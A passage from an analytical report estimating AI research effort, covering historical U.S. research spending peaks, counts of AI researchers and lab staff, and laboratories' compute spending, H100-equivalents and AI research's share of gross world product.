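Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, used a national survey of American workers' pay to show this effect. He found that federal research spending raised scientists' and engineers' wages significantly. The higher pay is a transfer from taxpayers to researchers rather than a waste for society, but it means that spending grows faster than research.

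*Defensive Hiring* argues that established firms hire researchers partly to drive up their wages, which makes them more expensive for potential competitors. The tactic works best when researchers are scarce. According to the paper, it helps explain why American productivity growth slowed between 1929 and 2020 while the number and pay of researchers rose. If so, some of the measured research effort served to prevent innovation. The paper doesn't claim that this is the only cause, and growth could also slow because ideas get harder to find.

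Jones and Summers reply that a shortage of talent isn't permanent. They cite research suggesting that many able Americans never become inventors because they grow up with little exposure to such careers, and they argue that education and immigration could increase the supply. They also cite studies that found high returns to additional research by companies and additional funding from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). These studies are good evidence that useful projects remain unfunded. But a country that doubled its research would change researchers' wages much more than one company does by hiring from another, so the studies are better evidence about small increases than about the fourfold expansion in Jones and Williams's calculation.

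The speed of the increase also matters. A coalition of supporters had asked for the NIH's budget to double over ten years, but the government doubled it in five, by 2003, and then held it roughly flat in dollar terms. A rapid rise encourages young people to start long training, but funding may have stopped growing by the time they finish.

### How high spending has gone

Past emergencies show how much of its output the United States has been willing to redirect. The figures for the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program come from the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009). Those for federal research in the 1960s come from National Science Foundation data, and those for wartime defense come from the White House budget office's historical tables.

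| Effort | Peak share of GDP | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 0.4% | 5 fiscal years from start to finish |
| Apollo program | 0.4% | 14 fiscal years, with a peak in 1966 |
| All federally funded research | about 1.9%, in 1964 | above roughly 1.5% for most of the 1960s |
| Defense in the Second World War | about 37% | about 3 years near the peak |

The Manhattan Project cost $2.2 billion between 1942 and 1946, about 15 times the original estimate of $148 million. At its peak, it took about 0.4% of the economy, equivalent to about $125 billion a year today. The share that went to research was smaller, because much of the money paid for uranium and plutonium plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford.

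The Congressional Research Service gives 1946 as the peak year, but this looks like a mistake. It puts peak spending at 1% of federal outlays and 0.4% of GDP, which implies total federal spending of about 40% of GDP. Federal spending was that high in 1944 and 1945, but it was only about a quarter of GDP in 1946.

Apollo cost $19.4 billion over 14 years. In 1966 the space agency NASA received $4.5 billion, about 0.6% of GDP, and $3.0 billion of that went to Apollo. Apollo's average annual cost was less than half its peak, and funding fell quickly once the program was close to its goal. Both programs had a single customer, the government, and anyone could tell when they had reached their goals. Federal energy research after the oil crises of the 1970s had several competing goals and had to produce things that private buyers wanted. It peaked at 0.1% of GDP.

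The ceiling on a single project is therefore much lower than the ceiling on research as a whole. In the 1960s the government was also paying for missiles, nuclear reactors, medicine and university science, and it funded about two-thirds of all American research. Federal research spending was 1.9% of GDP in 1964, nearly as large a share as all federal investment in 2018. The Congressional Budget Office's *Federal Investment* (2019) puts that total, which also includes education and infrastructure, at 2%.

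Federal research spending has not returned to that level. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics puts the federal research budget at $199 billion in the 2024 fiscal year and a preliminary $189 billion in 2025 (0.6% to 0.7% of GDP). Restoring the 1964 share would roughly triple the budget, adding about $400 billion a year. The 1960s show that a rich democracy can sustain much higher public spending on research for about a decade without wartime controls, at least when it feels threatened by a rival.

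The Second World War shows how much faster a country can shift resources when it accepts those controls. American defense spending rose from less than 2% of GDP in the 1940 fiscal year to about 37% by 1943, then dropped to around 5% by 1947. The government rationed food and fuel, controlled prices, drafted millions of men and stopped the production of civilian cars. Output also grew quickly as unemployed people found work, which meant that much of the extra military production did not have to come out of consumption.

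But the 37% is a ceiling on what a government can redirect to an emergency, and nearly all of it paid for soldiers, weapons and supplies. Car factories could switch to making tanks within months, but training physicists took longer. Even the Manhattan Project never took more than about 1% of federal spending. From February 1944 the leaders of Congress gave it what amounted to a blank check, so by then a lack of money was probably not limiting its size.

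## How many people do AI research

Between a few thousand and about a million people do AI research, depending on the definition. International statistics on researchers don't count those in AI separately, so analysts estimate their number from job advertisements, publications, conference attendance and company headcounts. Each of these sources covers a narrower group than the one before, but the narrower groups aren't entirely contained in the broader ones. For example, a professor who publishes on AI may never appear in data on company jobs.

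### People who build AI systems

The widest of these counts comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). *Identifying the AI Development Workforce* (Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita, 2026) estimates that 519,000 people worked in AI development in the United States in March 2026, about 0.3% of American employment. The count includes people who design, train, adapt or deploy AI systems, people who write the software around them, and project managers who contribute directly. It excludes people who only use AI tools in other jobs. The most common occupations are data scientist and data engineer, so many of these workers probably apply known methods rather than develop new ones.

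Experts first read 1,023 job advertisements and marked 230 as AI development. The CSET team then wrote more than 60 rules for recognizing such jobs. Some rules check for telltale phrases, while others use a language model to judge the duties in the advertisement. The team used the rules to label 50,000 more advertisements, then trained a classifier on them to separate AI development jobs from all others. The classifier found 1.6 million AI development jobs among the 484.6 million American job advertisements from January 2010 to February 2026. Of these, 331,445 were advertised in 2025, about four times the yearly average for 2010 to 2024.

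The team then estimated the number of AI developers in each occupation from the share of its job advertisements that were for AI development. That share was about 52% for data scientists, so if 100,000 people worked as data scientists, the team would count 52,000 of them. For machine learning engineers, the share was 94%. Adding up the estimates for all occupations gives the 519,000.

This step assumes that new advertisements have the same mix of work as existing jobs. Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita acknowledge that nobody has tested this directly for AI. AI development made up 0.3% of advertisements over the whole period, the same as its estimated share of employment, but 0.8% in 2025. If recent advertisements describe today's jobs better, the true number could be above a million. But a growing field advertises more jobs for each person it employs, so 0.8% is probably too high.

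False matches may also make up a larger share of the AI jobs the classifier counts than its test suggests. The reported scores imply that, of 108 advertisements, it caught 43 of the 45 for AI development and wrongly included 7 of the other 63. AI jobs were 42% of that test but are less than 1% of real advertisements. If the classifier wrongly included even 0.4% of all advertisements in 2025, half of the AI jobs it counted that year would be false. The real rate of wrong inclusions should be far below the rate in the test, because advertisements for nurses and truck drivers are easy to reject.

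The choice of definition affects the count much more than these errors do. CSET used to count everyone in a list of relevant occupations, whatever their duties. Applied to the same data, that method gives nearly 28 million American AI workers, which is 54 times the new estimate and about a sixth of all employed Americans.

### People who publish and invent

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, gives a narrower count based on data from Zeki, a company that identifies people through their research, data sets and models. It lists 220,520 AI authors and inventors in the United States in 2025, or 65 per 100,000 inhabitants. India follows with 50,460, Germany with 48,520 and the United Kingdom with 34,370. The total for the 21 listed countries is about 523,000.

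Zeki's total is close to CSET's only by coincidence. For the United States alone, CSET's number is 2.4 times Zeki's, as one would expect if many people who build AI systems never publish anything. Zeki's method also misses researchers whose employers keep their work secret, and it doesn't show what share of their time people spend on research.

Zeki doesn't cover China, but publications allow a rough estimate. According to Stanford HAI, China produced 17.8% of the world's AI publications in 2024, Europe 11.1%, India 7.6% and the United States 7.3%. If China had as many authors and inventors per publication as India, it would have about 120,000. At the European ratio it would have about 265,000, and at the American ratio about 540,000. Europe is probably the best comparison, because universities produce about 55% of AI publications in both China and Europe, and companies produce 17% or 18%.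 The estimate is weak because nearly two-fifths of publications had no known country.

Including China, the total is about 790,000 people, with a plausible range of 640,000 to 1.06 million. In 2017, the research institute of the Chinese internet company Tencent estimated that there were about 300,000 AI researchers and practitioners worldwide, about two-thirds of them in industry. Growth from 300,000 to 790,000 in eight years is about 13% a year, with a range of 10% to 17%. Tencent's definition appears to have been broader, which would mean the true growth was faster.

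The number of AI patents grew by about 29% a year between 2010 and 2024, from 3,866 to 131,121. Patent counts are a poor guide to the number of inventors because companies can file more patents without hiring anyone.

### People who go to the conferences

AI researchers publish much of their work at conferences. Stanford HAI counts about 101,000 attendances at major AI conferences in 2025, including 26,380 at NeurIPS, the largest. Someone who went to three conferences counts three times, so the number of different people is between about 26,000 and 101,000. The count includes people who watched online, and some attendees are recruiters or engineers who came to learn.

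About 8,000 people attended NeurIPS in 2017, so attendance has grown about 16% a year since then. Attendance understates demand in years when the conference sells out, as it did within about 12 minutes in 2018. Counting authors avoids this problem. The Canadian company Element AI found about 22,400 people who published at 21 leading AI conferences in 2018, 19% more than the year before. That was less than a tenth of Tencent's number from a year earlier, almost entirely because the two counts used different definitions.

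### People at the leading laboratories

Far fewer people work at the companies that build the most capable models. *AI companies*, a database from the research organization Epoch AI, records 52 employees at OpenAI in 2016. It aims to count full-time permanent staff and leave out part-time data contractors. By March 2026 OpenAI had 4,500 employees and planned to reach 8,000 by the end of the year, according to a Financial Times report described in The Indian Express' *OpenAI to nearly double workforce to 8,000 by end-2026*. The increase from 52 to 4,500 is growth of about 62% a year for nine years.

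When Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed to go public, it reported revenue of $6.6 million per employee over the past 12 months, up from $1.4 million the year before, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. Its total revenue over those 12 months was about $35 billion, with $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and about $2 billion in the last quarter of 2025, based on the annual figure in Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*. Dividing total revenue by revenue per employee gives about 5,300 employees, compared with about 1,900 a year earlier.

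Google DeepMind still had far more staff than either company in September 2025, according to Epoch AI (2025). The comparison is not exact, because OpenAI's total includes lawyers, salespeople and other support staff whose counterparts at Google may work outside DeepMind.

Most employees of these companies are probably not researchers. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) found that research made up only 12% of open jobs at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI in March 2026, while sales and related work made up 31% and 28%. If current staff had the same mix, Anthropic would have about 640 researchers and OpenAI about 315. Those numbers are probably too low, since sales made up a much smaller share of open jobs a year earlier. They may also leave out engineers who keep experiments running.

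*How much technical talent is there?* (Schons, Bermejo and colleagues, 2026) provides a second estimate, using three AI models to judge from LinkedIn profiles which employees could design and build new kinds of AI model. Depending on the model used, the count was 397 to 845 people at OpenAI and 1,285 to 1,803 at Google DeepMind. The study's final estimates are far lower, at 96 and 237, largely because its statistical method assumes in advance that about 1% of employees at a company of that size have these skills. That assumption is reasonable for a consulting firm but not for an AI laboratory.

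Based on these figures, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind together probably employ between 2,000 and 4,000 researchers. This excludes Meta, xAI and the Chinese laboratories. Fewer people work on AI safety. Stephen McAleese estimated in 2025 that about 1,100 did so worldwide, about 600 of them in technical research.

### Shares and growth

The table compares each group with a world population of 8.2 billion and with the 8.9 million researchers that UNESCO counted in 2018. That number has grown since, so the percentages of researchers are somewhat too high. The staff row counts 6,500 people at Google DeepMind, based on the LinkedIn profiles that Schons and colleagues found. LinkedIn can overcount. It also showed 6,500 people at OpenAI in August 2025, well above the 4,500 reported seven months later.

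| Group | People | Per million people | Compared with all researchers | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers, United States only | 519,000 | 63 | 5.8% | not known |
| AI authors and inventors, 21 countries | 523,000 | 64 | 5.9% | not known |
| AI authors and inventors, with China estimated | about 790,000 | 96 | 9% | about 13% since 2017 |
| Attendances at major conferences | 101,000 | 12 | 1.1% | 16% since 2017 (NeurIPS) |
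| All staff at three leading laboratories | about 16,000 | 2 | 0.2% | 62% since 2016 (OpenAI) |
| Researchers at those laboratories | 2,000–4,000 | 0.2–0.5 | 0.02–0.04% | not known |

The AI research workforce as a whole has therefore grown by perhaps 10% to 20% a year. The total number of researchers in OECD countries grew only 2.8% a year between 2003 and 2018, so the share working on AI has been rising.

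The leading laboratories have grown several times faster, but part of that growth comes from hiring professors and competitors' employees, which adds nothing to the world total. Migration likewise moves researchers between countries without adding to the total. Stanford HAI reports that the net flow of AI authors and inventors into the United States fell 92% between its 2022 peak and 2025. This slows the growth of the American workforce, but the people who stay away can still do research elsewhere.

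The total could still grow much further. Switzerland has 110 AI authors and inventors per 100,000 inhabitants, the highest rate among the listed countries. At that rate, the world would have about 9 million, which is 11 times the current estimate and about the same as UNESCO's count of all researchers. But Switzerland attracts talent from abroad, which not every country can do at once.

### How much each extra researcher adds

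These counts weight all researchers equally, but a small minority may produce most of the advances. In 1926 the statistician Alfred Lotka counted papers by chemists and physicists and found that for every 100 authors with one paper, about 25 had two, 11 had three, and a few had dozens. Under this pattern, about half of all papers come from a group no larger than the square root of the number of authors. If the pattern held for the 523,000 AI authors and inventors, about 720 of them would write half the papers.

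It is harder to tell who makes the important advances in AI, because the available measures conflict. Stanford HAI counted 95 notable AI models in 2025. Companies produced 92% of them, and OpenAI, Google and Alibaba alone produced 42. Yet companies produced only six of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024, down from 19 in 2022, and universities produced most of the rest. Companies now publish less of their best work, so citations probably understate their contribution. Both measures also count organizations, so they don't show how many people did the work, which can be hundreds for a single model.

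In 2025 OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered some of his employees signing bonuses of $100 million. Such offers suggest that companies see very large differences between researchers, but researchers' talent need not differ as much as their pay. If a researcher directs experiments on $1 billion worth of computing power and makes them 10% more productive, that alone is worth $100 million.

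If new researchers are as good on average as existing ones, ten times as many people do ten times as much work, however much individuals differ in ability. Growth in headcount adds less when a field has already hired the best people and has to recruit from those who are left.

Suppose the field hires strictly in order of ability, and the *k*th-best researcher contributes *k*<sup>−*a*</sup> times as much as the best. A higher *a* means greater inequality. When *a* is below one, the total effort of *n* researchers is roughly proportional to *n*<sup>1−*a*</sup>. The table shows the effect of a tenfold increase from 500,000 researchers.

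| Inequality (*a*) | Best researcher compared with the 10,000th | Effort after a tenfold rise in headcount |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | equal | 10 times |
| 0.25 | 10 times as productive | 5.6 times |
| 0.5 | 100 times as productive | 3.2 times |
| 1 (Lotka's pattern) | 10,000 times as productive | 1.2 times |

The last row is too pessimistic because paper counts exaggerate the differences between people. Senior scientists put their names on papers that their students and assistants helped produce. The middle row matches Price's rule that the number of good scientists grows only as the square root of the total.

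The field also doesn't hire strictly in order of ability. India has about 3.5 AI authors and inventors per 100,000 people, compared with 65 in America, and women make up less than a third of the total in every country that Stanford HAI lists. Talent is probably spread more evenly than that, so quality need not fall much if the field grows by recruiting people it has missed, though it probably will if the field mainly hires more people from the same universities. A tenfold rise in headcount would therefore probably bring less than a tenfold rise in effective research effort, but perhaps more than a threefold one.

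### How much talent is waiting

Schons and colleagues looked for unused talent among people who already work with technology. They wanted people who could train a model from scratch, turn a written method into working code and find out why training had gone wrong. They screened 2,121 organizations and found 403 consulting firms that offered machine learning services, with a combined 3.27 million employees.

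The study's central estimate is 1,121 people, with an 80% chance that the true number is between 252 and 3,165. That is about 0.03% of the employees, or one in 2,900. The study's text gives the share as about 0.01%, which doesn't match its totals. The share was much higher at small firms, at 2.6% of staff. Of the 403 firms, 81 employed nearly four-fifths of the talent.

The estimate is fragile because such people are so rare. When the researchers tested their method on 585 résumés that people had already judged, it wrongly accepted about 7% of the unqualified ones. At that rate, it would accept about 240,000 unqualified people among 3.27 million employees. To avoid this, the method starts by assuming how common the skill is. It assumes 0.1% for companies with more than 10,000 employees, so it can miss many qualified people there. It found only nine qualified people among Anthropic's 2,000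 employees, which the researchers themselves call implausible.

They also gave a practical test to eight organizations, not all of them from the list of consultancies. The organizations spent three days extending existing research code with a method for making a model forget specific information. Three scored above 90%, two did well enough for a conditional recommendation, and three failed. AI agents built on GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, models from the summer of 2025, scored between 30% and 40%.

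Some of the people in these firms can clearly do difficult research, but there aren't many of them. If the central estimate is right, hiring all of them would increase the research staff of the three leading laboratories by a quarter to a half, and the worldwide number of AI authors and inventors by about 0.1%. The consultancies were also a favorable place to look, since their staff already work in technology. The study counted only people who could start almost immediately, though, not those who could learn. A much larger group, including many of CSET's 519,000 developers, already has part of the training. But the successful consultancies preferred to have a senior researcher set the direction of the work, and senior researchers take much longer to train.

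## How much money and computing power go into AI research

AI researchers test their ideas on expensive chips, so a laboratory can spend far more on computing power than on pay. In the first nine months of 2025, the Chinese company MiniMax spent about three times as much on computing power for research as on its entire staff, according to figures Epoch AI took from its stock-market filing. At Z.ai, another Chinese company, the ratio was two and a half to one in the first half of that year.

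People often confuse three sums. Capital expenditure is what companies pay to buy chips and build data centers. A laboratory's compute bill is what it pays to use them, mostly as rent to cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The third sum is the part of that bill spent on research rather than on running finished models for customers.

| 2026 | Amount | Part of gross world product |
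|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure on AI chips and data centers, all companies | nearly $1 trillion a year | 0.8% |
| Compute bills of OpenAI and Anthropic | about $80 billion | 0.07% |
| Research part of those two bills | $44–57 billion | 0.04–0.05% |

The percentages assume a gross world product of $120 trillion, measured at market exchange rates because chips sell on a world market.

### Capital expenditure

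In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Epoch AI expected AI capital expenditure to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion during 2026, which it put at almost 1% of gross world product. This total covers the whole world, but it would equal about 3% of American GDP, compared with 0.4% for the Apollo program at its peak.

When spending is rising fast, the annual rate at the end of a year is well above the year's total, because analysts usually calculate the rate by multiplying one quarter's spending by four. The largest cloud companies have been raising their capital expenditure by about 70% a year. If all AI capital expenditure grew that fast and reached an annual rate of $1 trillion at the end of December 2026, the total for the year would be about $780 billion. That fits reasonably well with Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), which reported in April that the largest cloud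 companies alone would spend nearly $700 billion on AI in 2026.

Only part of this money buys chips that people can use now. Axios notes that some of it goes to leases and power contracts for future data centers, and some to maintaining existing systems. A typical data center that draws one gigawatt of power costs $38 billion to build and equip and $0.9 billion a year to run, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. At that price, $780 billion would pay for about 20 gigawatts of data centers, roughly ten times what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

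Capital expenditure now takes most of the operating profits of the cloud companies that lead the construction. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that the combined capital expenditure of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow (the money a business brings in before it invests) in the third quarter. A company that invests more than its operating cash flow has to borrow, sell shares or draw on its savings.

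Computing power has grown faster than the money spent on it. The world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, partly because chips give about 30% more computing per dollar each year, and partly because the existing stock was small compared with the year's purchases. To triple the stock in a year, companies must add twice what they already have, which is easy when most of it is only a year or two old but gets harder as the stock builds up.

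### What the laboratories pay

OpenAI spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025, according to the press reports used in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has testified that the company would spend $50 billion in 2026.

Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure was just under $10 billion for July to September 2026. At that rate it would pay almost $40 billion a year, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates that Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

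Anthropic's filings for its planned stock-market listing support the quarterly figure. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that the company's compute and infrastructure expenses rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, in the first nine months of 2026, which implies a total of about $18.8 billion. Subtracting the $8.95 billion spent in the first half leaves about $9.8 billion for the third quarter.

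| Compute bill | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $6.8 billion | $16.3 billion | $50 billion planned |
| Anthropic | $2.5 billion | $6.8 billion | $29–33 billion |

The low end of Anthropic's range for 2026 assumes that spending in the fourth quarter stays at the third-quarter level, and the high end assumes that it keeps growing fourfold a year.

Rising prices reduce the amount of computing a laboratory can buy with a given budget. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen by about 30% since the start of the year because demand outran supply. If a laboratory paid that increase on all its chips, spending four times as much would buy only about three times as much computing. The actual effect should be smaller, since laboratories rent most of their chips on long contracts at older prices.

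Anthropic has also promised to spend about $895 billion on purchases and leases, nearly all of it for computing. These contracts run for years, some into the 2030s, and most of the capacity doesn't exist yet, so the total does not represent this year's spending. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that the five largest deals would cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver, about three times Anthropic's bill for 2026.

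### The part that pays for research

Laboratories seldom publish how they divide their computing power. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic runs all its work on a shared pool of chips and doesn't say how it divides them. The estimates in the table therefore come from company accounts and press reports, and most required some arithmetic.

| Company and period | Research compute | Compute for serving customers | Research part |
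|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 73% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $8 billion | about $8 billion | about half |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least $5.9 billion | $2.4 billion | at least 66% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

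Research compute here includes training new models. The two Chinese companies use a larger share of their compute for research than the others do because they have few paying customers. OpenAI's research share fell in 2025 as it served more users, while Anthropic's appears to have risen, so the industry has no common trend.

The estimate of OpenAI's 2024 spending on research and training depends on a guess about its accounting. Press reports said OpenAI spent $3 billion on training, $1.8 billion on serving customers, and $1 billion on research, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which puts 2024 research spending at $2 billion and the total for research and training at $5 billion. If OpenAI spread the cost over three years, the total would be $6 billion. The reports also relied on documents from September 2024, so their figures for the last quarter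 were projections.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI divided its computing power roughly evenly between research and serving customers in 2025. Leaked accounts published in Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* suggest that research may have received more. The accounts list $7.81 billion for research and development in 2024. TechSpot reports that this expense rose to $19.18 billion in 2025, of which $10.59 billion went to Microsoft. If all of the Microsoft money paid for computing, research made up about 65% of OpenAI's spending on compute. The remaining $8.6 billion of research and development spending presumably went mostly to researchers' pay and other cloud companies.

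The $19.18 billion is therefore a poor measure of research compute, though people sometimes use it as one. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's projected spending on research compute that year at about $9 billion, roughly half as much.

Tom's Hardware calculated Anthropic's figure for 2026 by subtraction. Of the $8.95 billion compute bill for the first half of the year, $2.38 billion went to serving paying customers, and free access to Claude cost at most $640 million. That leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. Some of that internal use isn't research, such as drafting emails for salespeople. But Claude's work on experiments counts as research effort, and this kind of use is growing quickly. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, was doubling roughly every month in the period before October 2026.

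Anthropic's research became much easier to afford within a year. In the first half of 2025, the company spent at least $1.2 billion on research compute, more than its entire revenue of $1.16 billion. A year later, it spent about five times as much on research compute, but that was only 36% of its revenue.

Most research compute goes to work other than the final training runs of released models. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI spent about $500 million on these runs in 2024, or 10% of its spending on research compute. The rest went to experiments at different scales, generating artificial training data and basic research.

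GPT-4.5, a large model that OpenAI released in early 2025, probably accounts for most of the $500 million. Epoch AI estimates that its final run used between 40,000 and 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. Middle values of about 63,000 chips, 122 days and $2.10 give roughly $390 million. Even with the highest value for all three, the run would have cost $1.2 billion, less than a quarter of OpenAI's spending on research compute for the year.

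The final training run can shrink even when research effort grows. OpenAI used less computing for GPT-5's final run than for GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more in total, including experiments. Competitors can skip many of these expensive experiments once they know which methods worked.

### From gigawatts to chips

Companies often state their computing capacity as electrical power, because power limits the size of a data center. OpenAI reported 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Analysts compare laboratories that use different chips by converting electrical power into H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip introduced in 2022.

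Epoch AI measures a chip by how many simple calculations on 8-bit numbers it can do per second, according to its specification. The H100 can do 1,979 trillion. Amazon's Trainium2 can do 1,299 trillion, so it counts as 0.66 H100-equivalents. The conversion also uses the power each chip draws, including its share of the power for the server and nearby network equipment. An H100 draws 1,275 watts with its server, and other equipment adds about 14%, for a total of 1,453 watts.

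| Chip | Power with server and other equipment | H100-equivalents per chip | H100-equivalents per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1,453 watts | 1.00 | 688 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 2,090 watts | 2.53 | 1,211 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 871 watts | 0.66 | 754 |

OpenAI doesn't publish which chips it uses, so Epoch AI assumes that it rents Nvidia chips in the same proportions as Nvidia sells them, after a delay for installation. For the end of 2025, this implies a ratio of about 148 chips of the H100's generation to every 100 of the newer Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200. These 248 chips draw about 424 kilowatts and supply 401 H100-equivalents, or about 945 per megawatt. At that rate, OpenAI's 1,900 megawatts would support about 1.8 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's full model, which also includes older chips, gives 1.74 million, with a 90% chance that the true number is between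 1.25 and 2.19 million.

Much of that uncertainty is about what the 1.9 gigawatts include. Epoch AI is about 90% confident that OpenAI counts only the power for computing equipment. If the figure also includes cooling and other building systems, less power reached the chips, and OpenAI had just over 1 million H100-equivalents. The estimate also depends on the installation delay, since a longer delay means fewer of the efficient Blackwell chips were running by the end of the year.

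The estimate for Anthropic starts from a weaker source, a memo in which OpenAI told its own investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity. OpenAI has an interest in how large its competitor looks. About half of that power probably ran Trainium2 chips, which are less efficient than Nvidia's latest, so the estimate is about 860 H100-equivalents per megawatt, or 1.19 million in total.

Dividing a company's yearly cloud bill by the yearly price of a chip gives a separate check on how many chips it has. Anthropic was paying at a rate of about $3.6 billion a year at the end of 2024. At $1.95 an hour, one H100-equivalent costs about $17,000 a year, so Anthropic had about 209,000. For OpenAI at the end of 2025, this method gives 1.64 million, close to the 1.74 million estimated from power. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, at 506,000 and 384,000. Epoch AI prefers the power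 method because OpenAI disclosed its capacity for specific dates, while a yearly bill is a poor guide to how many chips the company had in December.

H100-equivalents are also based on maximum speeds. Real programs run more slowly, by an amount that depends on the chip and the task. Two laboratories with the same number of H100-equivalents can therefore do different amounts of research.

### The laboratories' share of the world's chips

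By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s. Not all of them were running, because installation takes time. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were in use if installation takes three months, and about 12 million if it takes six. The table uses 16 million to calculate the shares. SpaceXAI is Elon Musk's AI company, formerly xAI.

| Laboratory, December 2025 | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Share of chips in use |
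|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |
| All five | 6.1 million | | 38% |

OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 18%, within Epoch AI's own range of 15% to 20%. The five probably had less than half of the world's AI computing power, though they would have had 51% if installation took six months.

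The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because their parent companies use the same chips for other purposes. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing power but gave about half of that to its cloud business. Meta uses many of its chips to choose which posts and advertisements people see. Smaller AI companies, users of freely available models, and developers of image, biology and robotics models use much of the world's remaining AI computing power.

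These shares can change quickly. OpenAI's computing power more than quadrupled in 2025 while the world's tripled, which raised its share from about 7% to 11%. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent a whole data center from SpaceXAI, with computing power equal to about 300,000 H100 chips. The deal moved computing power between laboratories without adding to the world's supply. That supply is also growing fast. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped enough of the chips it makes with Google to equal 2 million H100s, more than OpenAI's entire capacity at the end of 2025.

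If the five laboratories all used between 50% and 65% of their computing power for research, as OpenAI did, their research took between 19% and 25% of the world's AI chips at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind probably employ between 2,000 and 4,000 researchers, so each researcher had roughly 600 to 1,500 H100-equivalents. At the 2024 rental price, these would cost $10 million to $25 million per researcher per year.

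### AI research as a share of gross world product

An estimate of total AI research spending has to avoid counting the same chips twice. Suppose a cloud company spends $38 billion on a one-gigawatt data center and rents it to a laboratory for $10 billion a year. Adding the two would count the data center twice, because the rent repays the $38 billion as well as covering running costs and profit. The total would come to $48 billion for the first year and $88 billion over five years. The same problem arises with the $10.59 billion of research money that OpenAI paid Microsoft, because Microsoft had already recorded the chips as its own capital expenditure.

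The distinction is harder to draw when laboratories build their own data centers. In November 2025, Anthropic announced plans to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure, and Epoch AI has identified nearly that much in borrowing for the project. An analyst can count either the construction cost when Anthropic or its partners pay it or the yearly cost of using the data centers afterwards, but not both.

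The estimate below includes the yearly cost of using chips but not capital expenditure. The low case covers only the five leading laboratories, while the high case covers everyone who develops AI methods.

| AI research spending in 2026, billions of dollars | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Research compute, OpenAI and Anthropic | 44 | 57 |
| Research compute, the other three laboratories | 22 | 62 |
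| Staff and other research costs at all five | 23 | 119 |
| Research compute everywhere else | not counted | 60 |
| Researchers everywhere else | not counted | 79 |
| Total | 89 | 377 |
| Part of gross world product | 0.07% | 0.31% |

The first row counts 50% to 65% of OpenAI's planned $50 billion as research, and 66% to 73% of Anthropic's $29 billion to $33 billion. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI don't publish comparable figures. Together they had about 1.1 times as much computing power as OpenAI and Anthropic combined at the end of 2025, so the high case assumes they spend 1.1 times as much on research compute. The low case assumes they spend half as much, because OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing faster.

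For staff and other costs, the low case adds 35% to spending on research compute, the same proportion as at the two Chinese companies. The high case doubles that spending, because OpenAI's research expenses in 2025 were about twice its spending on research compute. For the rest of the world, the high case assumes half as much research compute as at the five laboratories, which would take about a fifth of the chips those laboratories don't use. It also assumes that the world's roughly 790,000 AI authors and inventors spend half their time on research and cost $200,000 a year each.

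The middle of the range, taken as the geometric mean of the two totals, is about $180 billion, or 0.15% of gross world product. If all research takes about 2% of gross world product, AI accounts for about 8% of research spending, with a range of 4% to 16%. That is close to AI's share of the world's researchers, which is about 9% counting all AI authors and inventors. The agreement is weak evidence, because both figures depend on who counts as an AI researcher.

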